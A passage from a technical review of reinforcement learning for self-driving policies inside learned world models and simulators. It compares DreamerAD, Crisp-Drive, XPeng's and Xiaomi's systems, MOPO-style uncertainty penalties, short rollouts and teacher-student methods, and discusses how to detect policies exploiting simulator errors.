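To do this, the model receives the size of the step it should take as an extra input. For the smallest steps it trains as usual. For a larger step, it first takes two steps of half the size, in directions $\mathbf v_1$ and $\mathbf v_2$, and then learns to cover the same distance in one go:

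$$\mathbf v_{\text{target}}=\tfrac12(\mathbf v_1+\mathbf v_2)$$

If the first half-step has a direction of 1.0 and the second 1.4, the single step that replaces them should use their average, 1.2. Repeatedly doubling the step size this way reduces many small steps to one large one.

Yang and colleagues trained the reward network on scores from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives. For each training scene, they took 256 possible four-second paths and used NAVSIM's scoring program to rate each one on eight criteria, such as collisions, staying on the road and progress. They rated each path over its first half second, its first second and so on up to the full four seconds. The network learned to predict these ratings from the path, the latents of the real past frames and the predicted latents of the future.

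Rating each path at eight moments makes the reward dense. A path that hits a car after one second gets bad ratings at seven of the eight moments, while one that hits it after three and a half seconds gets bad ratings at only two. Without the dense reward, the final benchmark score was 0.7 points lower.

During reinforcement learning, the policy takes the real past frames as input and proposes a path. The system picks a group of similar paths from the prepared list, the world model predicts the latents along each, and the reward network scores them. Training then makes the paths with above-average scores more likely, using the same comparison within a group as RAD-2. The policy chooses a path only once, before the world model predicts the outcome, so it never has to continue from a bad position that its own driving caused.

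This stage took about eight hours on 32 chips. Preparing the world model had taken about four days and training the reward network about a week.

### How far the policy may explore

Yang and colleagues expected the world model to invent things on paths far from those people had driven, so they kept only paths that, after four seconds, end within 10 metres of the human driver's position along the road, within 5 metres of it to the side and within 20 degrees of the human's heading. The sideways limit is wider than RAD's, which is two metres.

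The limit along the road is stricter than it looks. In four seconds, a car braking gently at 1.25 m/s² falls 10 metres behind one that keeps its speed, and a car making an emergency stop from 50 km/h falls about 40 metres behind. The policy can therefore practise a hard stop only in scenes where the recorded driver also slowed down. The published examples fit this. Before reinforcement learning, the policy drives too fast towards stationary vehicles and hits them, and afterwards it stops behind them.

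The smoothness of the paths also affects the score. When Yang and colleagues replaced their list of paths with the random variations used by WorldRFT, a related system, the score fell from 87.7 to 86.6. They found that the random variations produced jerky paths, which made the world model hallucinate more and the reward network less accurate.

### What DreamerAD gained

The table compares DreamerAD with Epona on the second version of NAVSIM. All scores are out of 100.

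| | Epona | DreamerAD |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions that are its own fault | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 95.7 | 97.2 |
| Time to collision | 96.3 | 97.4 |
| Progress | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 85.1 | 87.7 |

The policy became slightly safer and slightly slower. On the first version of the benchmark, the collision score rose only from 97.9 to 98.0, and the largest safety gain was in staying on the road.

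It is less clear how much the imagined future contributed. When the original Epona predicted each frame in a single step, its predictions were badly blurred, but training with them still raised the overall score to 86.4, half of the full gain. With the improved model, increasing the number of steps from one to 16 made no difference. The reward network also receives the real past frames and the proposed path, which together often show that the car is about to hit something. It may have learned to judge many paths from those inputs alone.

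That could even be an advantage, because Epona's video responds too weakly to changes in speed, and a reward based entirely on it could not distinguish good braking from bad. In DreamerAD, the ratings come from recorded positions, so a path that leads into a parked car gets a bad rating even if the world model makes the car vanish. But then the policy is learning mainly from an imitation of NAVSIM's scoring program. It would be useful to compare this with training the same policy directly on the program's ratings, without a world model, but none of the main ablations does so.

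### What a NAVSIM score measures

Many of the driving policies in this field report a NAVSIM score, so it matters what the benchmark simulates. The policy receives real camera images from one moment of a recorded drive and returns a path for the next four seconds. The scoring program moves a simulated car along that path. In the version used by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, the other road users follow their recordings. The program then combines its ratings roughly as

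$$\text{score}=\prod_{\text{safety}} r_i\;\times\;\text{weighted average of the other ratings}$$

The safety ratings cover collisions, the drivable area, the direction of travel and traffic lights. The score is multiplied by each of these ratings, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The other ratings, such as progress, lane keeping and comfort, only raise or lower it. DreamerAD's reward is essentially the logarithm of this formula.

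NAVSIM is open loop in the sense that matters for compounding errors, although Yang and colleagues call it a closed-loop benchmark. The simulated car follows the policy's path, but the policy receives no new images along the way and can't revise its plan. The benchmark's developers describe it as "non-reactive".

DreamerAD is tested on photographs, so the policy can't have earned its score by exploiting artefacts of generated video. As with RAD, however, the test has the same faults as the training, because the same scoring program supplied the training labels and scored the test.

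The score is also very sensitive to small differences between paths. Zhang and colleagues searched a large list of paths for ones that stay within a metre of the human's on average but score zero, and found at least one for 85.8 per cent of their training samples. Some of these paths presumably clip a kerb or another car. A policy can therefore copy human drivers closely and still fail, and a modest amount of training on the right examples can raise the score.

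Zhang and colleagues used these failures as examples of what not to do. They didn't train their policy in a world model, and it scored 93.3 on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes, well above DreamerAD's 87.7. The two policies use different networks, so this doesn't show that one training method is better. But DreamerAD's claim to the best result was soon out of date, and scores can clearly improve a lot without any imagined driving. Zhang and colleagues' policy scored only 40.4 on NAVSIM's harder scenes. In HUGSIM, where a policy has to keep driving on rendered images, it scored 30.6 on that simulator's own scale.

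### When CARLA is the real world

CARLA can show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, which recordings of real streets cannot. Researchers can therefore also use it to check the imagined rollouts a policy trains on. They train a world model on CARLA drives, train the policy inside that model, and treat CARLA as reality. They can then repeat any imagined rollout in CARLA with the same actions to find errors in the predicted next states and rewards.

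Raw2Drive trains its policy with two world models, according to *Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The first learns from privileged information, such as exact positions available only from the simulator, and guides the second, which receives only raw sensor data. The resulting policy completed 50.2 per cent of the 220 CARLA routes in Bench2Drive.

Crisp-Drive gives better evidence of how much training on imagined drives helps. Its world model compresses images from several cameras into a latent state, predicts how that state changes, and estimates the reward from it. The policy then trained on 100,000 imagined drives of three seconds each, with the world model frozen. Three seconds leaves little time for errors to build up, but it is too short to complete an overtaking manoeuvre. Finally, the policy trained in CARLA on groups of six drives through the same situation.

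Han and colleagues started from a basic version and added parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Basic world model, imagined practice only | 65.2 | 45.3% |
| With a model that singles out relevant traffic | 75.4 | 54.9% |
| Basic world model, then practice in CARLA | 78.6 | 58.3% |
| Complete system | 84.1 | 63.2% |

Practice in CARLA raised the success rate by 13 percentage points, or about 28 routes. One would expect this gain if the policy had learned some things in the world model that weren't true in CARLA and then unlearned them. The gain could also come from more training, or from the different learning method in the last stage. Running that last stage inside the world model as well would separate these explanations.

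In the second row, the developers taught the model which road users matter to the ego vehicle, based on their distance and time to collision. The policy got most of the same benefit while training only on imagined driving. The model did worse with randomly assigned labels than with the real ones, so the extra network capacity doesn't explain the gain.

The Bench2Drive results also allow a rough check on NAVSIM. WorldRFT, which refines a latent planner with a collision-aware reward, scored 86.7 on NAVSIM's second version, against 85.1 for Epona. When Han and colleagues reran both in CARLA, WorldRFT had a driving score of 67.4 and Epona 69.2, a difference within the variation between runs. So WorldRFT's advantage on NAVSIM didn't carry over to continuous driving. The Epona rerun needs some caution, though, because it completed 48 per cent of routes overall but no more than 27 per cent in any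 of the five skills that the benchmark lists separately, and those figures are hard to reconcile.

Han and colleagues also put their policy on an automated guided vehicle, a small robot platform with six cameras, and describe its transfer to the real world as promising. The vehicle drives slowly, so this test is closer to the parking experiments than to driving in city traffic.

### Video rollouts at XPeng

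XPeng's simulator runs the usual closed loop and generates seven camera images at every step. Rollouts can last more than 30 seconds, roughly ten times as long as Crisp-Drive's. Engineers specify the paths of the other cars, so the video model doesn't determine whether they yield.

A world model needs memory to keep a scene consistent over a long rollout. *X-World 1.6* acknowledges that the model may not correctly restore part of a scene that has been hidden for a long time, or after the car has travelled far. To reduce this problem, engineers can supply a Gaussian reconstruction or a point cloud of the real place, which keeps the buildings and kerbs in place while the traffic changes.

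*X-World 1.6* points to RoXDrive's four terms for the reward, but adds that XPeng's own training system may work differently. That system has run from start to finish, and the company's road testers noticed improvements in the policy's driving, though XPeng gives no numbers for them. Testers who know they are driving a new version may expect it to be better, and an impression of smoother driving is weak evidence about rare accidents.

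The company does publish figures on the simulator, but they only compare the new version of the world model with the previous one, so they don't show how often the new one is right. When the same policy plans a path from real video and from generated video, the end points of the two paths are on average 20.9 per cent closer together with the new version. Reviewers also judged how faithfully each version reproduced known failures of a policy. The new version was better in 19 per cent of cases, about the same in 77.4 per cent and worse in 3.6 per cent.

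### Video rollouts at Xiaomi

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) further trains an existing policy with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that RAD also used. The world model generates images from a map, the positions of obstacles and the first frame.

The reward is hand-written. It depends on the positions of the car, the lanes and the obstacles, so it doesn't matter whether the video shows a crash. The policy earns up to one point for moving forward and loses one for a collision or for leaving the road badly. Discomfort costs points too, and so does a short time to collision $t_{\min}$:

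$$r_{\text{ttc}}=-\max\Bigl(0,\;\min\bigl(1,\;\tfrac{3-t_{\min}}{1.5}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The penalty is zero for a gap of three seconds or more, half a point at 2.25 seconds, and a full point at 1.5 seconds or less. Each term then has its own weight in the total.

Keeping the reward separate from the video is a sensible precaution here. Xiaomi's developers trained their model on more than 12 million samples, including about 78,000 of collisions from game engines, other video generators and public footage. But the last stage of training, just before the model serves as a simulator, uses only ordinary driving and robot data. The paper's example of a rear-end collision comes from the stage before that. Something like the Wisconsin dashcam test could test whether the final model still shows crashes as readily.

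Xiaomi tested the policy in the same simulator, on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes that it hadn't trained on.

| Policy | Collisions | Scenes completed | Shortest time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 1.4% | 80.3% | 0.50 s | 81.0% |
| ST-JEPA | 1.2% | 95.2% | 0.61 s | 84.7% |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.4% | 96.3% | 0.74 s | 84.5% |

The policy's collision rate is a third of ST-JEPA's, with almost no loss of progress, so it didn't get safer by stalling. But it had four collisions against ST-JEPA's 12, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

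DrivoR's result also shows how much a collision rate depends on the simulator. The same policy scored zero in half of the AlpaSim scenes, where the cameras and scoring rules were different. Even allowing for those differences, nobody could have predicted that result from the 1.4 per cent collision rate.

### A collision from behind

In one of Xiaomi's two illustrated examples, a vehicle has stopped temporarily in the lane ahead. ST-JEPA waits behind it, and another car hits the ego vehicle from the rear. The policy trained with reinforcement learning moves into the left lane when there is room and drives past. Xiaomi presents this as evidence of better planning.

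Overtaking may well have been the better choice. But a real driver who comes up behind two stationary cars would nearly always stop, whereas the simulated follower keeps going, like a car in log replay. The reward counts any overlap with another vehicle as a collision, whoever caused it, so the policy could learn to overtake where a patient driver would wait.

RAD shares this weakness, and a generative world model doesn't remove it. In both XPeng's and Xiaomi's systems, another program decides where the other cars go and the video model draws them there, so the cars' reactions can be no better than that program allows.

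### The evidence side by side

The table leaves out WorldRFT and Raw2Drive, whose main results above come from other groups' comparisons.

| | Simulator and rollout | Source of the reward | Where the policy was tested | Evidence from real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerAD | Latents, 4 seconds | Network trained on NAVSIM's ratings | NAVSIM, with real images | None |
| Crisp-Drive | Latents, 3 seconds, followed by CARLA | Network during imagined practice | CARLA | Slow robot platform |
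| X-World 1.6 | Video, can exceed 30 seconds | Details not published | XPeng's internal road tests | Testers' impressions, no figures |
| Xiaomi | Video | Formula based on map and positions | Xiaomi's own simulator | None for the trained policy |

comma.ai's steering policy has far more published road driving behind it than any of these. But Goff and colleagues trained it by imitation, and controlling the speed with the same method was still future work.

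### Two scores that nobody has plotted together

The most direct sign of model exploitation would be a policy whose score keeps rising in the world model while its score outside it levels off or falls. Seeing this requires both scores at several points during training. Ha and Schmidhuber had both scores for their Doom controllers at the end of training. None of the driving results above include both scores over the course of training. Crisp-Drive's table gives the score in CARLA but not in the world model, and Xiaomi gives a score only in its own simulator.

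The closest evidence comes from a separate test by Xiaomi, which ran six versions of its policy both in the simulator and in real cars. For dangerous lane changes and late braking, the simulator ranked the six versions in the same order as the road tests did. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one measure counts good results and the other bad ones. This is better evidence than most simulators have, but six points are also compatible with true correlations of only about 0.2 and 0.1 in strength. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* also doesn't describe the six versions as trained in the simulator. This matters because a simulator can rank other policies correctly and still misjudge one that has spent weeks learning what it rewards.

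CARLA would be the easiest place to fill the gap. A team could save Crisp-Drive's policy after every 10,000 imagined drives, producing ten versions, and run each on the 220 test routes. These 2,200 drives would show whether the two scores diverge and, if so, after how much training. Repeating the experiment with an imagined horizon of, say, six seconds instead of three would show whether longer rollouts make the scores diverge earlier.

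## What keeps a policy from exploiting the simulator?

At least one driving study reports a policy's score both inside and outside the model it trained in, though only at the end of training. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, trained a policy inside a learned model of highway traffic. The policy drove almost faultlessly according to the model's predictions, but it never reached the end of the road when tested among recorded cars. When they repeated the training with a penalty for entering situations where the model was uncertain, 73.5 per cent of drives succeeded.

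That penalty changes the reward. Other remedies shorten the rollouts or avoid using rendered images in reinforcement learning. Developers can combine any of these with further measures. RAD continues imitation learning and ends bad rollouts early, comma.ai limits the information taken from an image, and developers can also include crash videos in the world model's training data.

### Subtracting reward where the model is uncertain

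*MOPO* (2020) gives a general form of the penalty, for policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates how wrong the model might be about what follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how much reward the policy loses for it. If $\lambda u$ is always at least as large as the amount by which the model's error can inflate the return, the penalised return in the simulator can't exceed the real return, so a policy that scores well after the penalty must also do well on the road.

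Estimating $u$ is the hard part, because nobody knows the model's true error in situations that nobody recorded. Engineers usually train an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same recordings, each from a different random start or on a different random sample of the data. The models' predictions agree where examples are plentiful, because every model has to fit those examples, and spread out where the data doesn't constrain them. Engineers use this spread as $u$.

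*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that $u$ should measure uncertainty from a lack of data, not real randomness in the world. A busy junction is hard to predict even for a perfect model, and penalizing this randomness would teach the policy to avoid junctions. In practice, the two are easy to confuse. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO's developers tried only one estimator, which relies on the randomness the models predict.

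Henaff and colleagues used a cheaper substitute for an ensemble. They ran one network several times, each time switching off a random selection of its units (a technique called dropout), and added up the variances of its outputs:

$$U=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}_k\bigl[f_k(s,a)_j\bigr]$$

where $f_k(s,a)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the prediction from run $k$. The model had learned from 45 minutes of traffic-camera footage with 5,596 car paths. It predicted a simple overhead picture of lanes and boxes, along with the car's position and speed. The policy's cost was high when the car came close to others or crossed lane markings.

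| | Cost predicted by the model | Uncertainty | Average distance | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1,081 | 15 m | 0% |
| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 169 m | 73.5% |
| Constant speed and direction | – | – | 87 m | 16.2% |
| Recorded drivers | – | – | 209 m | 100% |

The policy trained without the penalty had a better predicted cost than the one trained with it, but did much worse than a car that just kept its speed and direction. This is a clear case of model exploitation, and the penalty removed most of it. But the test used log replay and had no camera images, so it did not test for shortcut learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the same kind of penalty with PPO for real robots. RAD also uses PPO, so it could probably replace its fixed two-metre limit with such a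 penalty if its simulator could estimate $u$.

### Five models with the same blind spot

An ensemble can only detect errors that its members don't share. In the earlier merge example, success is worth +1, a crash is worth −20, and the true crash rate is 10 per cent. Suppose five models predict crash rates of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 5 per cent. The merge's predicted value then averages +0.62, so a policy without a penalty would merge. But the predicted values have a standard deviation of 0.41. If that is $u$ and $\lambda$ is 2, the penalized value is −0.19 and the policy waits, even though every model predicted a crash rate of half the true rate or less.

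Suppose all five models predict a crash rate of 0.9 per cent because they were all trained on recordings in which other drivers made room. Their spread is zero, so there is no penalty and the merge keeps its false value of +0.81. Adding more models trained on the same recordings wouldn't help. Optimistic bias is this kind of shared error, so an ordinary ensemble is weakest where a missed error does the most harm. If some of the models were also trained on crash videos, their predictions for the merge might differ, which would be worth testing.

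The penalty has other drawbacks. Training five large video models takes about five times the computation of training one. The penalty also discourages every rare manoeuvre, including an emergency swerve that would have been right. And it doesn't prevent shortcuts, because a policy can use an artefact as a cue in a scene where all the models predict the same outcome.

### Rewarding uncertainty behind a safety gate

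Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, do the opposite and pay the policy extra for uncertainty. Their network proposes a path and predicts the camera images and depth maps the car would record along it. The images consist of tokens from a fixed list, as in GAIA-1. If the network spreads its probability over many possible tokens, the prediction has high entropy, which Sheng and colleagues rescale to a bonus $b$ between 0 and 1. The path's reward is

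$$R=\begin{cases}\text{NAVSIM score}+\lambda b & \text{if the NAVSIM score is above }\delta\\ \text{NAVSIM score} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They argue that the network has seen only expert driving, so high entropy means a path is unlike anything the experts did. If such a path is also safe, the policy has found a good manoeuvre that imitation couldn't have taught it. The argument for MOPO is that the model's errors are largest on these same unfamiliar paths, and a search for the highest score will pick paths where the errors raise the score.

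The two arguments are compatible because the world model has a different role in each. In MOPO, it determines what happens next and therefore the reward. In ExploreVLA, NAVSIM's scoring program computes the path's score from recorded positions, and the predicted images affect only the bonus. If a parked car vanished from the predicted images, a path through the car would still get a bad score. But if the safety score also came from the world model, the bonus would push the policy towards the model's errors.

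The measured benefit is small. The scores below are for NAVSIM's first version.

| Reward during reinforcement learning | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 88.50 |
| Uncertainty bonus only | 88.53 |
| NAVSIM score only | 90.19 |
| Both | 90.36 |

The bonus adds 0.17 points to the 1.69 gained from ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference that would need repeated training runs to confirm. The best result used a gate of $\delta=0.9$. With lower gates, the score was between 90.21 and 90.25. About 99 per cent of the sampled paths already scored above 0.6, so the lower gates excluded almost nothing. (The 93.7 in the paper's abstract comes from choosing the best of six paths.)

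Sheng and colleagues also tested how the bonus responds to changes in speed and direction, using 1,000 scenes of straight driving. Changing the car's speed moved its path an average of 5.8 metres from the human's but produced a bonus of only 0.04, while changing its direction moved the path 2.2 metres and produced a bonus of 0.29. They conclude that the bonus is a better measure of new behaviour than distance is. The low bonus for speed changes could also mean that the predicted images respond weakly to speed, as Epona's video does. In that case, an emergency stop, which is rare in recordings and important to learn, would earn almost no bonus.

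ExploreVLA shows that rewarding uncertainty can be harmless when safety is scored separately. But its policy plans one path per scene and never drives on from where that path leads, which Sheng and colleagues call a limitation because the policy gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. For the same reason, ExploreVLA doesn't test whether the policy exploits a simulator.

### Short rollouts from recorded situations

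Engineers can also end each simulated drive before errors build up. Janner and colleagues do this in model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). The method picks a real state from the stored data, runs the policy in the learned model for $k$ steps from there, and trains the policy on the result. A separate network, the critic, estimates the return after those $k$ steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as trusting the model only over short windows around states the agent has already visited.

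The best length is a compromise. Suppose the new policy differs from the one that collected the data by $\epsilon_\pi$ per step, the model errs by $\epsilon_m$ per step, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Janner and colleagues bound how far the real return can fall below the estimate, and two of their terms combine to give

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\epsilon_m\right]$$

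A longer rollout shrinks the first term, because less of the estimate depends on data from the old policy, but increases the second, because the model's errors add up. The sum is smallest when $\gamma^k$ is about $\epsilon_m/\epsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten steps a second, the best rollout length is about seven seconds if the model error is half as large as the change in the policy, and about one second if it is 90 per cent as large. If the two are equal, the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because the bound is very loose and nobody can measure these quantities well for driving.

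Short rollouts limit how far ahead the policy can see the consequences of its actions. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which rollouts have no length and the policy learns to maximise only its immediate reward. In driving, a car might move into an empty lane that ends four seconds later. A one-second rollout stops before the lane ends, so the critic has to predict the consequences.

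In MBPO's original setting, the agent can also correct the model by returning to the real environment, which is mostly not possible in driving. If the model predicts too good an outcome somewhere, the agent goes there, gets a bad result and adds it to the training data. Henaff and colleagues point out that this correction never happens when the data is fixed. A company could collect new drives with each version of its policy, but it couldn't let the policy crash to get the data it needs to correct the model.

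In Waabi's highway study, Zhang and colleagues generated more training data with little extra computation. They took drives from their simulator and calculated the reward the car would have received on a different path if everyone else had moved exactly as before. That assumption becomes less accurate over time, so they used this data only to learn the reward over the length of one planned path. They learned the rest of the value from drives in the simulator, where other cars react. Their policy passed 86.5 per cent of the test scenarios and crashed in 2.6 per cent, compared with 81.4 and 4.8 per cent for the best standard method choosing among the same paths. They tested in the same simulator they trained in, so the result shows faster learning but gives little evidence about whether the policy exploits the simulator.

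Henaff and colleagues found that longer rollouts helped a lot, which seems to contradict the case for short ones. Their uncertainty penalty probably explains the difference. The penalty applies at every step, so a long rollout also discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar situations several seconds later. Without such a penalty, a long rollout mainly gives the policy more chances to exploit the model's errors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) combines the two ideas by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

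Short rollouts reduce errors that build up over a drive, such as drifting lane markings, but do little about errors that appear immediately. Vista left out most crashes even when it started half a second before impact, so a policy could exploit that fault in a very short rollout. Short rollouts don't reduce shortcut learning either, since an artefact can be present in the first frame.

### Reinforcement learning without images

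Another option is to give no images to the policy trained on reward. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) divides training between two policies, each in its own simulator. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning in PufferDrive, which represents the street as map lines and boxes instead of images. The student, an existing camera policy already trained on human driving, drives in Gaussian-splatting scenes in AlpaSim. It learns from the teacher through DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. In each situation the student reaches, the system puts the teacher in the same place, lets it drive for a few steps, and trains the student to plan that path.

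Da Col and colleagues fine-tuned two public policies on 1,669 reconstructed scenes and tested them on 441 others. As in the earlier AlpaSim tests, a failed scene scores zero. Otherwise the score depends on progress.

| Training | TransFuser | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| Published version | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Imitation of human paths on rendered images | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Student drives, and learns to return to the human path | 32.9 | 30.7 |
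| OPTED | 41.8 | 37.1 |

Much of VaVAM's improvement came from adapting to the rendered images and the new scenes, since plain imitation had already raised its score to 25.2. Imitation made TransFuser worse, so its gain must come from training in situations that its own driving led to. TransFuser caused a collision in 23.4 per cent of scenes, up from 10.2 per cent, but it also drove further before failing, and Da Col and colleagues calculate that the distance between collisions hardly changed. The teacher scored 64.8 in the same test, so the students learned only part of its driving ability.

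Training a student from a teacher takes far less rendered driving than direct reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment without images, a student needed 6,800 nine-second drives to reach 95 per cent of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. At the speed Da Col and colleagues achieved when running VaVAM in AlpaSim on eight chips, 6,800 drives would take about 14 hours and 6.2 million would take about 17 months. The policy trained by direct reinforcement learning had a slightly higher final score, 93.9 against 93.0, and drove about a fifth further between infractions.

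Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) separates the policy from the simulator more strictly, using a student camera policy that never enters a simulator during training. Its teacher, DriveRL, trained on 96 chips for about 21 hours, or about 52 billion steps and 330 years of driving based on the published settings. For each moment in a set of recorded drives, the teacher receives the positions of the road users and plans a path, and the student learns to produce that path from the real photographs. The teacher can also plan for a different destination, such as a right turn where the human went straight, so one photograph can be paired with several paths.

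DriveZero scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the recorded human drivers. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes to its training raised this to 95.3. On HUGSIM, with no special training for it, DriveZero scored 39.4 without the simulated scenes and 46.6 with them. The best earlier policy scored 38.5.

It is less clear that the reinforcement learning made the student a better driver. In a comparison with a smaller network, training on human paths gave a NAVSIM score of 93.92 and training on the teacher's paths gave 93.61. Training on the teacher's paths gave the higher score, 94.41, only after the developers added the alternative destinations. The student also learns to choose among its proposed paths using NAVSIM's ratings, so part of its high score comes from training on the test's formula, as with DreamerAD.

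### What the teacher passes on

In both systems, a policy can no longer gain reward from a fault in the images. If a rendered trailer vanishes from one angle, this doesn't affect the teacher, which receives the trailer's box from the map program. The student might reach that angle by accident, but it gets no reward for driving through the trailer because it is trained only to match the teacher's path.

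Shortcut learning remains possible in OPTED. The student trains on rendered images, and when it has drifted to one side, the teacher's path usually leads back. Rendering artefacts grow with the same displacement, so they help predict the teacher's path, as they did at comma.ai. Da Col and colleagues reduce the risk by freezing the image-processing part of the network and training only the planning part. The frozen part can't learn to detect artefacts, but the planning part can still use any trace of them in the frozen part's output. Da Col and colleagues don't report a version without freezing, so its effect is unknown.

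DriveZero's basic version avoids rendering artefacts by training only on photographs, but its student never practises recovering from its own mistakes, which is also the weakness of ordinary imitation learning. Neither system has yet combined real images with practice in situations that the policy's own actions led to. It's hard to see how one could, because nobody has photographs of places the policy reached only in simulation.

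A student policy can also learn shortcuts from a teacher that observes more than it does. A teacher that receives every object's bounding box brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a van. The student sees only the van, so it learns to brake for whatever visible cues happen to accompany hidden cyclists in the training scenes. Da Col and colleagues acknowledge this difference in observations and leave it to future work.

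The student copies any habit its teacher learns from errors in the traffic model, such as forcing its way into gaps. OPTED's teacher plans among replayed cars. DriveRL's training scenes are half log replay and half rule-based cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and pedestrians always follow their recordings.

DriveRL beat the recorded human drives in all six of its nuPlan tests, but those tests use the same two kinds of traffic. Xiaomi's developers evidently don't consider this traffic sufficient for the road, because for real vehicles they retrained the teacher with other cars controlled by copies of the policy, even though this made almost no difference in nuPlan (93.11 against 93.01). They then demonstrated it on a crowded urban road, using the car's object detection instead of perfect bounding boxes. They published a video but did not report the distance driven or the number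 of takeovers.

A hand-written reward can also leave things out. DriveRL's reward has no term for red lights. When the developers added one in a separate experiment, the share of scenes in which the policy ran a red light that the human driver had obeyed fell from 3.9 to 2.0 per cent. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations, so choosing a policy by those scores would have meant choosing the one that ran more red lights.

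### Scoring the policy in a second simulator

None of these remedies proves that a policy hasn't found an error in the simulator to exploit. Scoring saved copies of the policy both inside and outside the simulator during training, as suggested for Crisp-Drive, could reveal many such cases. A fuller test would score them in the training simulator, in a second simulator with different errors, and on either real recordings or a test track. In either test, the warning sign is a score that keeps rising in the training simulator but not elsewhere.

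When developers test for exploitation by comparing a policy's scores in two simulators, the score in the training simulator should come from scenes the policy hasn't trained on. Otherwise, they might mistake memorised streets for exploitation. The second simulator must not share the suspected fault. If both use log replay, in which other cars repeat their recorded movements and can't brake in response to the policy, a policy that learns to outrun those cars will improve in both. Changing one component at a time would also help to locate the fault.

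| The score stops improving when the second simulator has | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A different renderer but the same traffic | The policy relies on artefacts or on a fault in the images |
| The same renderer but different traffic | The policy relies on how the simulated drivers behave |
| A different vehicle model only | The policy relies on unrealistic steering or braking |

With 400 scenes and a collision rate of 10 per cent, chance alone can move the measured rate by about three percentage points either way, so detecting a small divergence would take thousands of scenes.

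Real recordings are the weakest of the three places to test a policy, because they can't show what happens after it leaves the human's path. On rendered versions of recorded drives, TransFuser's planned paths were nearly three times as far from the human's after OPTED as after plain imitation, yet it drove much better, so a growing distance from the human's path isn't a warning sign by itself. A more useful check would be to run each saved copy of the policy on matching real and rendered images. If its plans for the two differ more as training goes on, the policy is learning to treat rendered images differently. A test track is best for testing reactions, as in the staged braking suggested for RAD.

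None of the driving studies above carried out this whole test. REAP tested finished parking policies from three simulators in a real car, and DriveZero ran finished policies in HUGSIM. OPTED's results on a private leaderboard come from AlpaSim again, so they can't expose a fault in it.

Henaff and colleagues came closest, since they scored policies both in the learned model and against recorded traffic. Their scores at the end of training show that the unpenalised policy went wrong, but not when. It might have driven well for a while before it found the model's errors, in which case stopping training early would also have been a remedy. They released their data and test environment, and the policies work on small overhead images, so someone could repeat the experiment with little compute and record both scores throughout training.
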